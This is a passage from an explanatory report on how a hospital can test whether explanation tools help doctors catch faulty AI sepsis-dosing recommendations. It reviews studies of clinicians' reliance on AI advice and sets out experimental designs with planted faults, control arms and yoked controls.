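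No one knows how many faults these inspections missed, either. Three discoveries could be an excellent result or a poor one, depending on whether the policy had three faults or thirty. Planting faults solves this problem, though only for the planted faults, because the evaluators know how many there are.

When a policy and a doctor disagree, reviewing the case without an explanation tool may not reveal which of them was wrong. Zhang and colleagues read the notes of 50 patients whose doctors had departed from the policy's advice, hoping to learn why. The notes contained general plans, such as reducing the vasopressor as tolerated, but no reasons for the specific treatment.

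The hospital can find out what the tool adds by giving it to one group of doctors and giving another group only the same records, recommended doses and time limit. Suppose both groups catch all four hazard-based faults, but doctors with the tool catch an average of three of the four hidden faults, compared with one for the others. The tool then helps doctors catch an average of two more of the eight faults, both hidden. The hospital would need to calculate separately how many doctors it needs to establish such a difference. The second group matters because people can find some problems without help. In the coffee experiment, 42 per cent of people worked out, without any explanation, that a necessary object was missing.

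Even a clear advantage may apply only to the policy tested. An importance chart can expose a policy that relies on the previous dose, but not one that recommends a rare treatment because six patients happened to survive it. A display of the past patients used to estimate each value could reveal the second fault but miss the first. The hospital's specialists should choose the faults and spread them over at least two different policies, because a supplier could choose faults that its tool is good at finding.

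## Measuring what explanations do to treatment decisions

A doctor who can find a planted fault may still let a bad recommendation influence the dose she prescribes. The hospital therefore needs to measure how much the system's advice changes doctors' doses and how much the explanation adds to that change. Researchers have tried this in several experiments, but some of their abstracts suggest stronger conclusions about explanations than the designs can support.

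### Influence and appropriate reliance

The simplest measure is dose shift, the difference between what doctors prescribe for a patient with advice and without it. If doctors who see no advice give the woman with pneumonia an average of 100 ml of fluid an hour, and doctors who see the advice give her an average of 150, the dose shift is 50 ml an hour. Whether that is large depends on the system's recommendation, since 50 ml is most of the way from 100 to a recommended 160 but only a tenth of the way to a recommended 600.

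Weight of advice takes this distance into account. The doctor chooses a first dose, sees the recommendation and then chooses a final dose:

weight of advice = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

A doctor who starts at a dose of 100, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 150 has a weight of (150 − 100) / (300 − 100) = 0.25. She would score 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it. The formula gives strange results when the first dose is already close to the recommendation. A doctor who starts at 100, sees 105 and ends at 110 has a weight of 2, although she barely changed the dose. Averages can also mislead, because 0.5 may mean that half the doctors followed the advice completely and half ignored it.

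Whether a high weight of advice is good depends on whether the advice is right for the patient. If the woman is short of fluid and needs the full 300 ml, a weight of 0.25 means that her doctor made too little use of good advice. If her lungs are already wet, the same weight means that the advice led her doctor to add 50 ml an hour of fluid that could harm her. An explanation that doubled the weight would help in the first case and do damage in the second.

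Evaluators therefore have to know which recommendations are sound. They can then report how often doctors follow sound recommendations (correct acceptance) and how often they refuse faulty ones (correct rejection). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a more detailed version of these measures that also uses the first decision. For sepsis, a panel of specialists would have to decide which doses are acceptable.

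| First dose | Recommendation | Final dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Sound | Acceptable | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Unacceptable | Sound | Unacceptable | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Acceptable | Faulty | Acceptable | Correct self-reliance |
| Acceptable | Faulty | Unacceptable | Incorrect reliance on the AI |

Suppose doctors initially chose an unacceptable dose in 20 cases where the system's advice was sound, and corrected 12 of them after seeing the advice, a rate of 0.60. In another 30 cases, they initially chose an acceptable dose but the advice was faulty, and they kept the dose acceptable in 24, a rate of 0.80. If an explanation raises the first rate to 0.75 and lowers the second to 0.65, doctors are following the system more without getting better at telling when it is wrong.

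Combining the rates at which people follow correct and incorrect advice into one score can hide mere compliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, points out that people who follow every suggestion from an accurate system will perform well just by complying. If 80 per cent of recommendations are right and an explanation makes people follow both right and wrong ones five percentage points more often, the share of correct decisions rises by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points.

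An experiment from November 2026 shows why the rates should be reported separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations in plain language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

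*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) notes that asking for a first dose also keeps participants from simply anchoring on the AI's recommendation. It also lets researchers compare the final decisions with the best decisions anyone could make by combining the person's information with the AI's. But a bedside screen will usually show the recommended dose before the doctor has committed to one of her own, so an experiment that asks for a first dose may understate the system's influence in the hospital.

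### The vignette experiment with 86 doctors

Nagendran and colleagues showed doctors the AI Clinician's doses, with or without five measurements as an explanation. They compared different doctors' prescriptions for the same patient, rather than asking each doctor for an initial dose before showing the AI's. The 86 intensive-care doctors, 31 of them senior, had a median of 11 years' experience. Each completed 16 trials on a computer, the first four as practice, and in each trial chose a fluid rate and a vasopressor dose for the next hour. The main experiment used 24 patients from the Boston records.

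Every doctor worked under all four conditions, with different patients in each. In the baseline condition, the doctor saw only the patient's data. In the peer condition, the doctor also saw a chart of the doses other doctors had given to patients in the same state. The other two conditions showed the AI's doses, with or without the explanation.

| What doctors saw | Fluid shift, ml an hour | p-value | Vasopressor shift, micrograms per kg per minute | p-value |
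|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

All shifts are relative to the baseline condition. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the condition made no difference. The AI's doses clearly influenced prescriptions. Doctors took about the same time in each condition, between 79 and 83 seconds.

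The researchers counted a change in either direction as positive, so the average shift would be above zero even if every doctor ignored the screen. The main experiment produced 86 × 12 = 1,032 decisions, or about 11 for each patient in each condition if they were evenly spread. If doctors' fluid rates for the same patient typically differ from the average by 150 ml an hour, two groups of 11 doctors would differ by about 50 ml an hour through chance alone. This may be why a shift of 70 ml in the peer condition was far from statistically significant. The measure also doesn't show whether doctors moved towards the recommended dose or away from it.

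Nagendran and colleagues concluded that the explanation had no more influence than the AI's doses alone. The two shifts are similar, but the reported tests compare each condition with the baseline, so they can't show that the two AI conditions are equivalent. The published standard deviations for fluid are 83 ml without the explanation and 60 ml with it. If these describe the spread across the 24 patients, a rough 95 per cent interval for the effect of adding the explanation runs from 47 ml less to 37 ml more. The explanation could therefore have halved the AI's influence or raised it by about 40 per cent. To show equivalence, researchers would have to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, then find that the whole interval lies within that range.

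The result on self-reports is more useful to the hospital. After the experiment, doctors rated the explanations' usefulness from 1 to 5, with an average of 1.97 among senior doctors and 2.22 among doctors in training. Neither these ratings nor attitudes to AI predicted how closely a doctor followed the explained recommendations. Experience had no clear effect either, although more experienced doctors stayed slightly closer to the recommended vasopressor dose (p = 0.047). The researchers treated that association as not significant, which is reasonable with so many tests, but they did not adjust any of their results for the number of tests.

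Doctors' prescriptions became more alike when the recommended dose was lower than their usual dose, but more varied when it was higher, perhaps because some doctors accepted a high dose while others rejected it. This matters to a hospital that hopes a dosing system will make care more consistent.

None of this shows whether the explanation improved treatment, because the recommendations came from the real AI Clinician and nobody knows which of them were right.

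### Unsafe recommendations in a simulated ward

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, moved the task to a simulation suite in London to test whether physicians would stop dangerous AI advice. The room had a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a screen for the AI, and a researcher played the bedside nurse. Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians each made one treatment decision for each of six patients with sepsis, giving 228 trials. Each physician saw four safe AI recommendations and two unsafe ones. The first was always safe, so that physicians would begin with some trust in the system.

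The physicians examined the patient and chose a fluid rate and a vasopressor dose for the next hour. They rated their confidence and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's help, or a second opinion if they were senior themselves. They then saw the AI's recommendation with its explanations and answered the same questions again. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. This last question distinguishes disagreement from a belief that the dose is dangerous.

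Physicians stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations (63 of 76) and 29 per cent of the safe ones (44 of 152). They could evidently tell the two apart, but they would still have let 13 unsafe treatments go ahead.

The abstract gives a higher figure for unsafe recommendations, with 92 per cent of clinicians rejecting them compared with 29 per cent for safe ones. The 92 per cent includes physicians who would not have stopped the treatment but had asked for senior help. Festor and colleagues argue that a senior colleague would most likely have rejected the dose. That may be true, but the 29 per cent doesn't include requests for help. Physicians asked for help after 36 per cent of safe recommendations, so counting safe recommendations the same way would give a figure between 36 and 65 per cent. The hospital should use 83 per cent for unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent for safe ones,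 and report requests for help separately. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion 70 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for seniors, so the safety of their decisions depends on someone being available to give one.

A physician who stops the automatic treatment may still be influenced by its recommendation when choosing a dose. Physicians changed their prescriptions in 46 per cent of trials. The weight of advice did not differ reliably between safe and unsafe recommendations, but the average vasopressor dose shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by only 0.01 after safe advice. These results are compatible because the same weight produces a larger shift when the recommendation is further from the physician's initial dose. For example, a physician who starts at 0.10 and moves a fifth of the way towards any recommendation would prescribe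 0.11 after a safe recommendation of 0.15 and 0.18 after an unsafe one of 0.50. She could reject the 0.50 as dangerous and still nearly double her own dose. The hospital should therefore record the dose a physician prescribes after rejecting a recommendation.

The researchers invented the recommendations and made the unsafe ones extreme. In one case, the system recommended a large increase in vasopressor for a patient who had infected, leaking heart valves and whose blood pressure was already high. Almost any intensive-care doctor could object to that without an explanation. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the stopping rate. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10 per cent of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. The tasks and doctors differed, but the contrast is a reason not to expect 83 per cent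 for a subtle fault such as the planted lactate error. The physicians in Festor and colleagues' study also faced no time pressure and knew that the system had been validated only on old records, which may have made them more careful.

In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, a researcher playing the nurse followed a script and tried three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave in and accepted a dose they had wanted to stop. The abstract's 5 per cent is therefore based on two people, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 17 per cent. A real nurse whom the physician has known for years might be more persuasive. But in most hospitals the nurse is more likely to question a dangerous dose than to defend it, and the study did not test whether such questioning would help.

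### What the physicians looked at

Every recommendation in the simulation came with four explanations at once. One described in words how much better the recommended action scored than the alternatives. The others showed the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important measurements, and the three past patients who had most influenced the recommendation. No physician worked without explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations contributed to the 83 per cent.

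A companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), used glasses fitted with cameras to record where physicians looked. The glasses worked properly for only 19 of the 38 physicians. Physicians made an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) on the AI screen when the recommendation was unsafe, 37 per cent more than the 704 they made when it was safe. Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Physicians did not look back at the chart, monitor or patient significantly more after seeing an unsafe dose than after a safe one.

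Physicians' fixations on the explanations averaged 75 with safe advice and 94 with unsafe advice. The researchers reported no appreciable difference, although the second average is about 25% higher. The intervals around the two averages overlap, and a calculation after the experiment showed that it had too few participants to detect a difference reliably. It therefore remains unclear whether physicians looked at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe.

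Physicians also could not have learned much about the unsafe doses from the explanations. For each patient, the researchers used the same four explanations whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe. A careful physician might have noticed that the explanations did not fit the dose, but could not have discovered the cause of the error, because no real system had produced the dose. A properly planted fault avoids this problem. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that their design confounded the safety of the advice with the quality of the explanation. They suggest a better test with six conditions, in which safe and unsafe advice each come with a good explanation, a poor one or none.

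Gaze is also an imperfect measure of use. A long text takes more fixations to read than a bar chart, and someone can stare at a chart without understanding it. For the hospital, eye tracking is most useful for finding out whether doctors saw a warning. Click records can show much the same thing if doctors have to click a button to see the warning.

### Wrong advice about antidepressants

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) examined another treatment decision and did include conditions without explanations. In the study, 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician answered 17 questions: five with no recommendation, eight with a good one and four with a bad one. The researchers told participants that each recommendation came from a different model,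 so that one error would not make them distrust the next recommendation.

Five experts in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as the worst choice (0), a fair choice (0.5) or the best choice (1). Each clinician's score was the experts' most common rating for the drug the clinician chose. Some recommendations had no explanation, and some had a placebo, a sentence that gave only the type of data the system had used. Others had an explanation that listed four features of the patient's history or gave relevant prescribing rules, such as a preference for sedating drugs in patients with insomnia.

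| Explanation | Average score with good advice | Average score with bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Without advice, clinicians scored 0.357 on average. Bad advice lowered the average to 0.299 overall, and no type of explanation prevented this. Good advice raised it to 0.384, an increase that could be due to chance. Clinicians would have scored 0.667 if they had always followed the system, so they gained little from good advice, and explanations did not fix this either.

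Jacobs and colleagues emphasise that clinicians did significantly worse with bad advice and a list of patient features than with no advice. That doesn't prove that the list lowered their scores, because clinicians scored 0.262 with the list and 0.298 with the same bad advice and no explanation, and this difference was not significant. With bad advice, clinicians scored highest when they saw the prescribing rules, perhaps because the rules reminded them of a reason against the recommended drug, but that difference was also too small to be reliable.

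This is stronger evidence about explanations than the simulation provides, because some participants saw the same kind of advice without explanations. But the researchers recruited participants mainly through social media, and each question was a single choice about a patient described in a few lines. The explanations were fixed, so clinicians couldn't ask why the system had not chosen another drug.

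### Showing how the system did on similar cases

A tool can also show how often the system has been right in similar cases. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article for physicians, recommends this based on a study with 272 participants. But the study's results don't support the claim in the article's abstract that this information was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident".

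In the original study, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), members of the US public judged whether people in California earned more or less than $80,000, a task that required no medical knowledge. Each participant made 40 judgements, and the AI was wrong in eight. One group had no AI. The other groups saw the AI's prediction, either alone or with one of three additions: a statement that the AI was right 80 per cent of the time, its confidence in that prediction, or its accuracy for similar people.

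The researchers calculated that local accuracy by training a decision tree to predict where the AI would make mistakes. Each end point of the tree grouped similar people, and the display showed the share of that group the AI had classified correctly.

| What participants saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
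| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

When shown either confidence scores or local accuracy, people gave between one and two more correct answers out of 40 than with no AI. Stating the overall accuracy made no reliable difference. The later article's abstract does not mention that confidence scores did at least as well as local accuracy.

The AI's eight errors are more informative. In four of them, confidence and local accuracy were low, as they should be when the AI is wrong. In these cases, participants who saw local accuracy had about 0.55 times the odds of following the AI, compared with those who saw only its prediction. In the other four, both figures were high and therefore misleading. Compared with showing only the prediction, showing local accuracy multiplied the odds of following the AI by about 1.9, and showing confidence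 scores multiplied them by about 2.8. Local accuracy may be less harmful than confidence scores in this situation, but the difference between them was not significant.

Behzad and colleagues found that people respond sensibly to a reliability figure, so their judgements improve if the figure is right and get worse if it is wrong. Participants learned the correct answer after every judgement and could therefore find out how far to trust the display, but doctors rarely get such feedback on a dose.

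A sepsis tool can't display this kind of accuracy, because nobody knows the right doses. A supplier could instead show how many similar patients received the recommended dose, or how often a panel of specialists judged the system's advice acceptable for such patients. Either figure could wrongly reassure a doctor, for example if none of the similar patients had the complication that makes the dose dangerous for this one. If a tool displays such figures, the hospital should test it with faulty recommendations that have high reliability figures as well as faulty ones that have low figures.

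### What ratings can and can't predict

Doctors' opinions of an explanation are easy to collect, and suppliers often present them as evidence. In the interview study *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other staff strongly supported SHAP charts of the measurements behind a prediction. One clinician said of the top-ranked measurement, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance," but a match with a clinician's first guess doesn't show that a recommendation is safe.

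Clinicians' behaviour has repeatedly failed to match such opinions. The vignette experiment showed no link between the two, and in the simulation Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful physicians rated an explanation and how much they looked at it. Physicians rated the display of influential past patients by far the lowest, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. But they looked at it more than at any of the other three, relative to the space it took up, perhaps because it contained the most text. Among the antidepressant prescribers, those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for those with no familiarity. But the more familiar clinicians tended to rate the recommendations as more useful.

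Clinicians' confidence is also a poor guide to how advice and explanations affect their decisions. Jacobs and colleagues found that clinicians were about equally confident with good advice, bad advice and no advice. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the age of a foetus first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with explanations as well. The explanations did not significantly change how much clinicians relied on the model or how much they said they trusted it, but their confidence rose. Some may have felt surer because they were doing the task for the third time.

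Other studies have found that ratings correlate with behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on an AI followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed the advice. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that clinicians accepted advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with a SHAP chart or the result alone. Their trust, satisfaction and usability ratings also correlated with acceptance.

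These findings are compatible with the negative ones, because the studies asked about different things and measured different behaviour. People may have a rough idea of how much they follow a system in general without knowing whether a particular explanation changed a particular dose. Ratings can help designers find confusing charts, but they shouldn't count towards the pass mark.

### Do explanations do little, or only simple ones?

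The experiments could mean that explanations generally do little to improve treatment decisions. The antidepressant study compared several types of explanation with none and found that no type counteracted bad advice. In the vignette experiment, the explanation had no visible effect on doses. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* used explanations in ordinary language instead of charts and still found that people were no better at overriding wrong advice. Nagendran and colleagues also describe an experiment outside medicine in which both good and bad explanations increased the AI's influence. People may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality without examining its content.

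Another possibility is that simple explanations do little in static cases. The explanation in the vignette experiment covered only how the system had grouped the patient, and some doctors said the listed measurements made no physiological sense. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews earlier experiments and finds that lists of important features rarely help people rely on AI appropriately. A likely reason, suggested by the title, is that an explanation is useful if it lets the user check the answer.

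Evidence from medical images fits this second reading. A radiologist who sees a highlighted area on an X-ray can look there and decide whether it contains a lesion. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites a study in which such highlighting made radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate than showing them the AI's answer alone did. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* also concerns chest X-rays and, as its title indicates, links explanations that users can verify to closer checking of the image. A list of five measurements beside a vasopressor dose gives a doctor nothing similar to check. She might have something to check if she could raise the lactate and watch the dose fall, but none of these experiments with doctors allowed that.

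The results also vary between studies, and explanations sometimes help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 reporting that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In one of these, explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. Three of the 11 also reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short.

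The closest published comparison to repeated dosing comes from diabetes. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested a system that uses medical knowledge to recommend insulin doses and explain them. With its help, junior clinicians chose doses more accurately and senior clinicians hardly improved, but both groups became more confident. Much of the juniors' improvement may have come from the recommended doses rather than the explanations.

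Experiments that test single decisions can also miss how the effect of advice accumulates. Suppose the woman's doctor intends to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, the system recommends 300 at every step, and the doctor always moves a quarter of the way from the current rate towards the advice. The doctor gives 150 ml an hour at hour 0, about 188 at hour 4 and about 216 at hour 8. A one-step experiment would measure a weight of 0.25, but after three steps the doctor has moved 1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58 per cent of the way from 100 to 300. A real doctor might instead notice fluid in the patient's lungs at hour 4 and stop following the advice. An explanation could matter more then than at the first dose, because the doctor can compare the system's reasons with how the patient responded. Neither sepsis experiment could detect this, since doctors in both made only one decision per patient.

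The second reading is therefore better supported. Most of the explanations in these experiments were too limited to reveal why a recommendation was wrong, and in the simulation they were unrelated to the error. This shows only that better tools remain untested, so a supplier can't use the weakness of earlier explanations as evidence that its own explanations work. The hospital should assume that an explanation tool does nothing to protect patients until doctors who use it reject more faulty doses than doctors who see the same recommendations without it, and do so without rejecting more sound ones.

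## Designing the comparison and sizing the study

An experiment that compares doctors with and without the explanation tool can answer different questions, depending on what the doctors without it see instead. A study with too few doctors can easily miss a benefit or a danger.

### Which comparison answers which question

*Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (2023), an economics methods paper, distinguishes two kinds of control group. Researchers can measure the effect of giving information by using a control group that gets none, or compare two pieces of information by giving the control group different information. A hospital may want to do both, and it can choose from five groups, or arms. The results below are invented.

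| Arm | What doctors see besides the patient's data | Acceptable final doses |
|---|---|---|
| No system | Nothing | 70% |
| Recommendation only | The dose | 62% |
| Uninformative explanation | The dose and a text of equal length that has no bearing on it | 66% |
| Static explanation | The dose and a fixed set of explanations | 66% |
| Interactive explanation | The dose and the same explanations, which doctors open and change as they like | 70% |

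A supplier that ran only the recommendation-only and interactive arms could truthfully report a gain of eight percentage points, but the hospital would not learn that doctors did just as well with no system as with the interactive tool. If the supplier compared only the interactive tool with no system, it would find no difference and miss that the recommendations alone made doctors do worse and the tool offset that harm. Without the uninformative arm, the static explanation would seem to help because of its content. In these figures, uninformative text of the same length helps just as much, perhaps because it makes doctors pause.

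A convincing uninformative explanation is hard to write. In *Using Psychological Characteristics of Situations for Social Situation Comprehension in Support Agents* (2021), the control group read that someone should attend a meeting "because it is spring". Doctors would notice that a reason like that is irrelevant and might distrust the recommended dose as well. A true description of the data the system receives, laid out like the real explanation, would be less conspicuous.

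The no-system arm needs a different outcome, because doctors who see no recommendation can't reject a faulty one. Evaluators can count final doses that a panel of specialists considers acceptable, but the result depends on how many faulty recommendations they include. Suppose doctors with the interactive tool chose an acceptable dose in four of eight cases with faulty advice and ten of 12 with sound advice, which gives the 70 per cent in the table. If only 2 per cent of recommendations were faulty, matching the hazard rate of the original AI Clinician, the same doctors would choose an acceptable dose about 83 per cent of the time. Evaluators should therefore report faulty and sound cases separately and weight the results by how often they expect each kind of case on the ward.

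### Interactive against static explanations

The largest recent experiment on this question found that explanation tools made people worse at resisting bad advice. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, had 306 people judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice, which was right 70 per cent of the time. One group saw only the advice. Each of the other four groups also had one explanation tool: a dashboard with five types of explanation, a chatbot with fixed menus, a version of that chatbot that referred to the user's own reasons, or a chatbot run by a language model.

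| What participants had | Average minutes | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 22 | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 50% | 29% |
| Menu chatbot | 52 | 60% | 23% |
| Menu chatbot using their reasons | 45 | 52% | 26% |
| Language-model chatbot | 62 | 48% | 11% |

The last two columns cover only cases where the participant and the AI initially disagreed. All four tools significantly reduced people's resistance to wrong advice, and the language-model chatbot reduced it significantly more than the dashboard did. Only the menu chatbot reliably increased the use of correct advice. Overall accuracy was between 62 and 67 per cent, with no significant difference between groups.

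He and colleagues found no significant difference in understanding between the dashboard and the two menu chatbots. Users of the language-model chatbot were significantly worse than the other three groups at naming the features that mattered most to the AI. These results don't support the claim in the abstract that the conversational interface led to better understanding than the dashboard.

The experiment had no arm with static explanations. Dashboard users could also choose their explanations and change an applicant's details, so the results show the danger of adding an explanation tool but not whether interactivity caused it. A hospital should still take this danger seriously, since a supplier may well offer a language-model chatbot as an improvement.

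*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with fixed help. Forty-two people learned to predict bicycle rentals with a deliberately weak model, which made errors such as predicting higher demand in strong wind. Everyone saw charts of how each feature affected the prediction. One group could also ask a language-model chatbot about the charts, and the other could read prepared questions and answers. Participants then made new predictions without help and tried to identify where the model went wrong.

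Both groups predicted better than the model. Chatbot users identified 34 per cent of the error regions and the other group 31 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. No measure differed significantly between the groups. But everyone had help, so the study can't show whether either kind contributed. Feedback on 16 practice predictions could also have helped participants, as could knowing from experience that few people cycle in very strong winds. Kruschel and colleagues plan to add a group without help in their full study.

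An older experiment is closer to the hospital's problem because it concerned policies that act over many steps. In *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, Qian and Unhelkar (2022) asked 24 people to learn how three simulated robots behave. Participants saw 25 examples of each robot's actions. An algorithm chose the examples for one robot, the participant chose them for another, and for the third the participant could mix the two methods. Participants then predicted the robot's action in 20 situations.

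Participants' predictions scored higher with the mixture than with the algorithm's choices alone for every robot. For a recycling robot the averages were 90 and 68 per cent, though only eight people learned about that robot by each method. Across all three robots, the effect of the teaching method on these predictions was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The comparison also changed both the algorithm and the participants' freedom to choose examples. Participants did about as well when they chose every example themselves as they did with the mixture, which suggests that the freedom to choose was useful.

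Interaction may help mainly when a policy does something unexpected. In *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), ten people had five minutes to question a chatbot about a software agent's actions. They found the conversation helpful when an action surprised them, but not when it matched their expectations. An experiment that uses only routine sepsis cases could therefore miss the benefit of an interactive tool.

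People may learn a policy better when they choose what to look at, as ASQ-IT's small test also suggested. Chatbots have so far slowed users down without a demonstrated gain in accuracy. None of these experiments involved doctors choosing treatments, so the hospital can't assume that either result will hold for its own tool.

### When every user sees something different

Every doctor in a static arm gets the same explanation, but in an interactive arm one doctor may raise the patient's lactate value and watch the dose fall, while another opens a single chart and closes it. Sivaraman and colleagues had this problem with a sepsis screen on which the predicted risk changed with the treatment plan the physician selected. They note that such adaptable screens make it harder to isolate what influenced the physician.

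Using the logs to compare doctors who used a feature with those who didn't can make an ineffective tool look useful, because more careful doctors may be more likely to use the feature. Suppose 50 doctors have the tool. Twenty of them raise the lactate, and 16 of these (80 per cent) catch the planted fault. Of the 30 who leave the lactate alone, 12 (40 per cent) catch it. The feature seems to double the success rate. But 28 of the 50 doctors with the tool caught the fault, and if 28 of 50 doctors without it also did, the tool made no difference to the number who caught it. The doctors who raised the lactate did better because they were more careful.

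The main analysis should therefore include every doctor in her assigned arm, whether or not she used the tool. Logs can help explain the result, within limits. In the loan chatbot experiment by Wijekoon and colleagues, ten of the 29 people who could ask follow-up questions explored only two of the three purposes on offer, compared with two of the 25 who could not. The researchers took this as a sign that the follow-ups had satisfied the ten, but the logs would have looked the same if those people had stopped because they were tired.

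The comparison should also control for time. In the loan study, people who used the language-model chatbot spent nearly three times as long as those who saw only the advice, so any difference between the groups could come from the extra time. The hospital can give every arm the same three minutes per case and let the control group spend them on the patient's records. This penalises a slow tool, which is fair because a bedside doctor can't wait for it. Giving each arm the same number of examples, as in the robot experiment, is better for measuring how much people learn from each one. If a doctor gives up on a faulty case, the evaluators should count it as a miss, because excluding it would make the tool that caused her to give up look better than it is.

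The hospital should also leave doctors free to ignore the tool. The study by He and colleagues required chatbot users to view at least two types of explanation in each conversation, so its results don't show what people would do if they could skip the explanations.

Researchers use yoked controls to separate the benefit of choosing from the benefit of the information. One person explores freely, and a second person sees the same things in the same order. *Active navigation enhances children's spatial but not episodic memory* describes earlier studies that used this design in memory games, where adults consistently recognised objects better if they had controlled the sequence themselves. In the sepsis experiment, a yoked doctor would watch a replay of another doctor's session with the same patient and then choose a dose.

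The replay can be unfair to the yoked doctor because it may confuse her with choices she wouldn't have made. For example, she may be wondering about the patient's lungs when the recording shows a change to the lactate value. *An In Vivo Study of Self-Regulated Study Sequencing in Introductory Psychology Courses* paired students with similar scores on an initial test, and a hospital could pair doctors by experience.

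In *Do it yourself*, Brod, Holstein and colleagues (2025) studied 95 children aged five to seven who were learning what determines how much water an object displaces. Some children predicted the result of each experiment themselves. The others saw predictions presented as another child's, which a statistical model had generated to match what a child with the same starting beliefs would predict. Both groups saw the same experiments. On new problems, the children who made their own predictions scored 75 per cent and the others 67 per cent.

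The difference was barely significant on a one-sided test, and nobody has a comparable model of how an intensive-care doctor explores a dosing policy. But the difference suggests that a yoked group can do slightly worse even when its information is well matched.

Most hospitals don't need a yoked arm at first. *Self-controlled practice and nudging during structural learning of a novel control interface* argues that yoking becomes useful only once people who choose for themselves have outperformed a group without that control. If doctors using the interactive tool outperform those given static explanations, a yoked arm can show the supplier why. If yoked doctors do as well as those who choose their own views, the supplier could build a fixed screen from the views doctors choose most often. A simpler check is to show one group randomly selected explanations. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025)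 included such an arm when it compared ways of showing how a program's behaviour had changed, and found that examples selected for their contrast helped people judge the change more accurately.

Developers can also switch features on and off one at a time. *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition* (2026), a paper on perception, warns that comparisons between active and passive participants often change several forms of control at once. In a sepsis tool, these forms of control include choosing the patient, changing a measurement and deciding when to stop.

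### Letting the patient respond

Sepsis treatment is a series of decisions, but Festor and colleagues asked for only one per patient in their simulation. They explain that several decision points would have multiplied the possible scenarios and left fewer similar situations to compare. With three levels of fluid and three of vasopressor, there are nine possible paths after one decision and 729 after three.

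Instead of writing 729 scenarios, specialists can write rules for how the simulated patient responds. For example, if the woman with pneumonia gets a large volume of fluid at hour 0, her lungs are wet at hour 4. The rules should give the same result whenever two doctors choose the same doses, so that chance doesn't cause differences between them. The evaluators shouldn't simulate the patient with the supplier's predictor, because it may make the same mistakes as the policy. The policy has to run live so that each recommendation and explanation fits the patient's state after the doctor's earlier doses.

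The simulation must also carry the effects of each error into later steps. Suppose the system makes a faulty recommendation at each of three steps, and two doctors each accept one. The first doctor accepts too much fluid at hour 0, notices fluid in the patient's lungs at hour 4 and stops giving it before the patient deteriorates. The second accepts a cut in the vasopressor at hour 4, and her patient's blood pressure stays below 50 until hour 8. Both doctors reject two of the three faulty recommendations, but only the second leaves her patient in danger for four hours.

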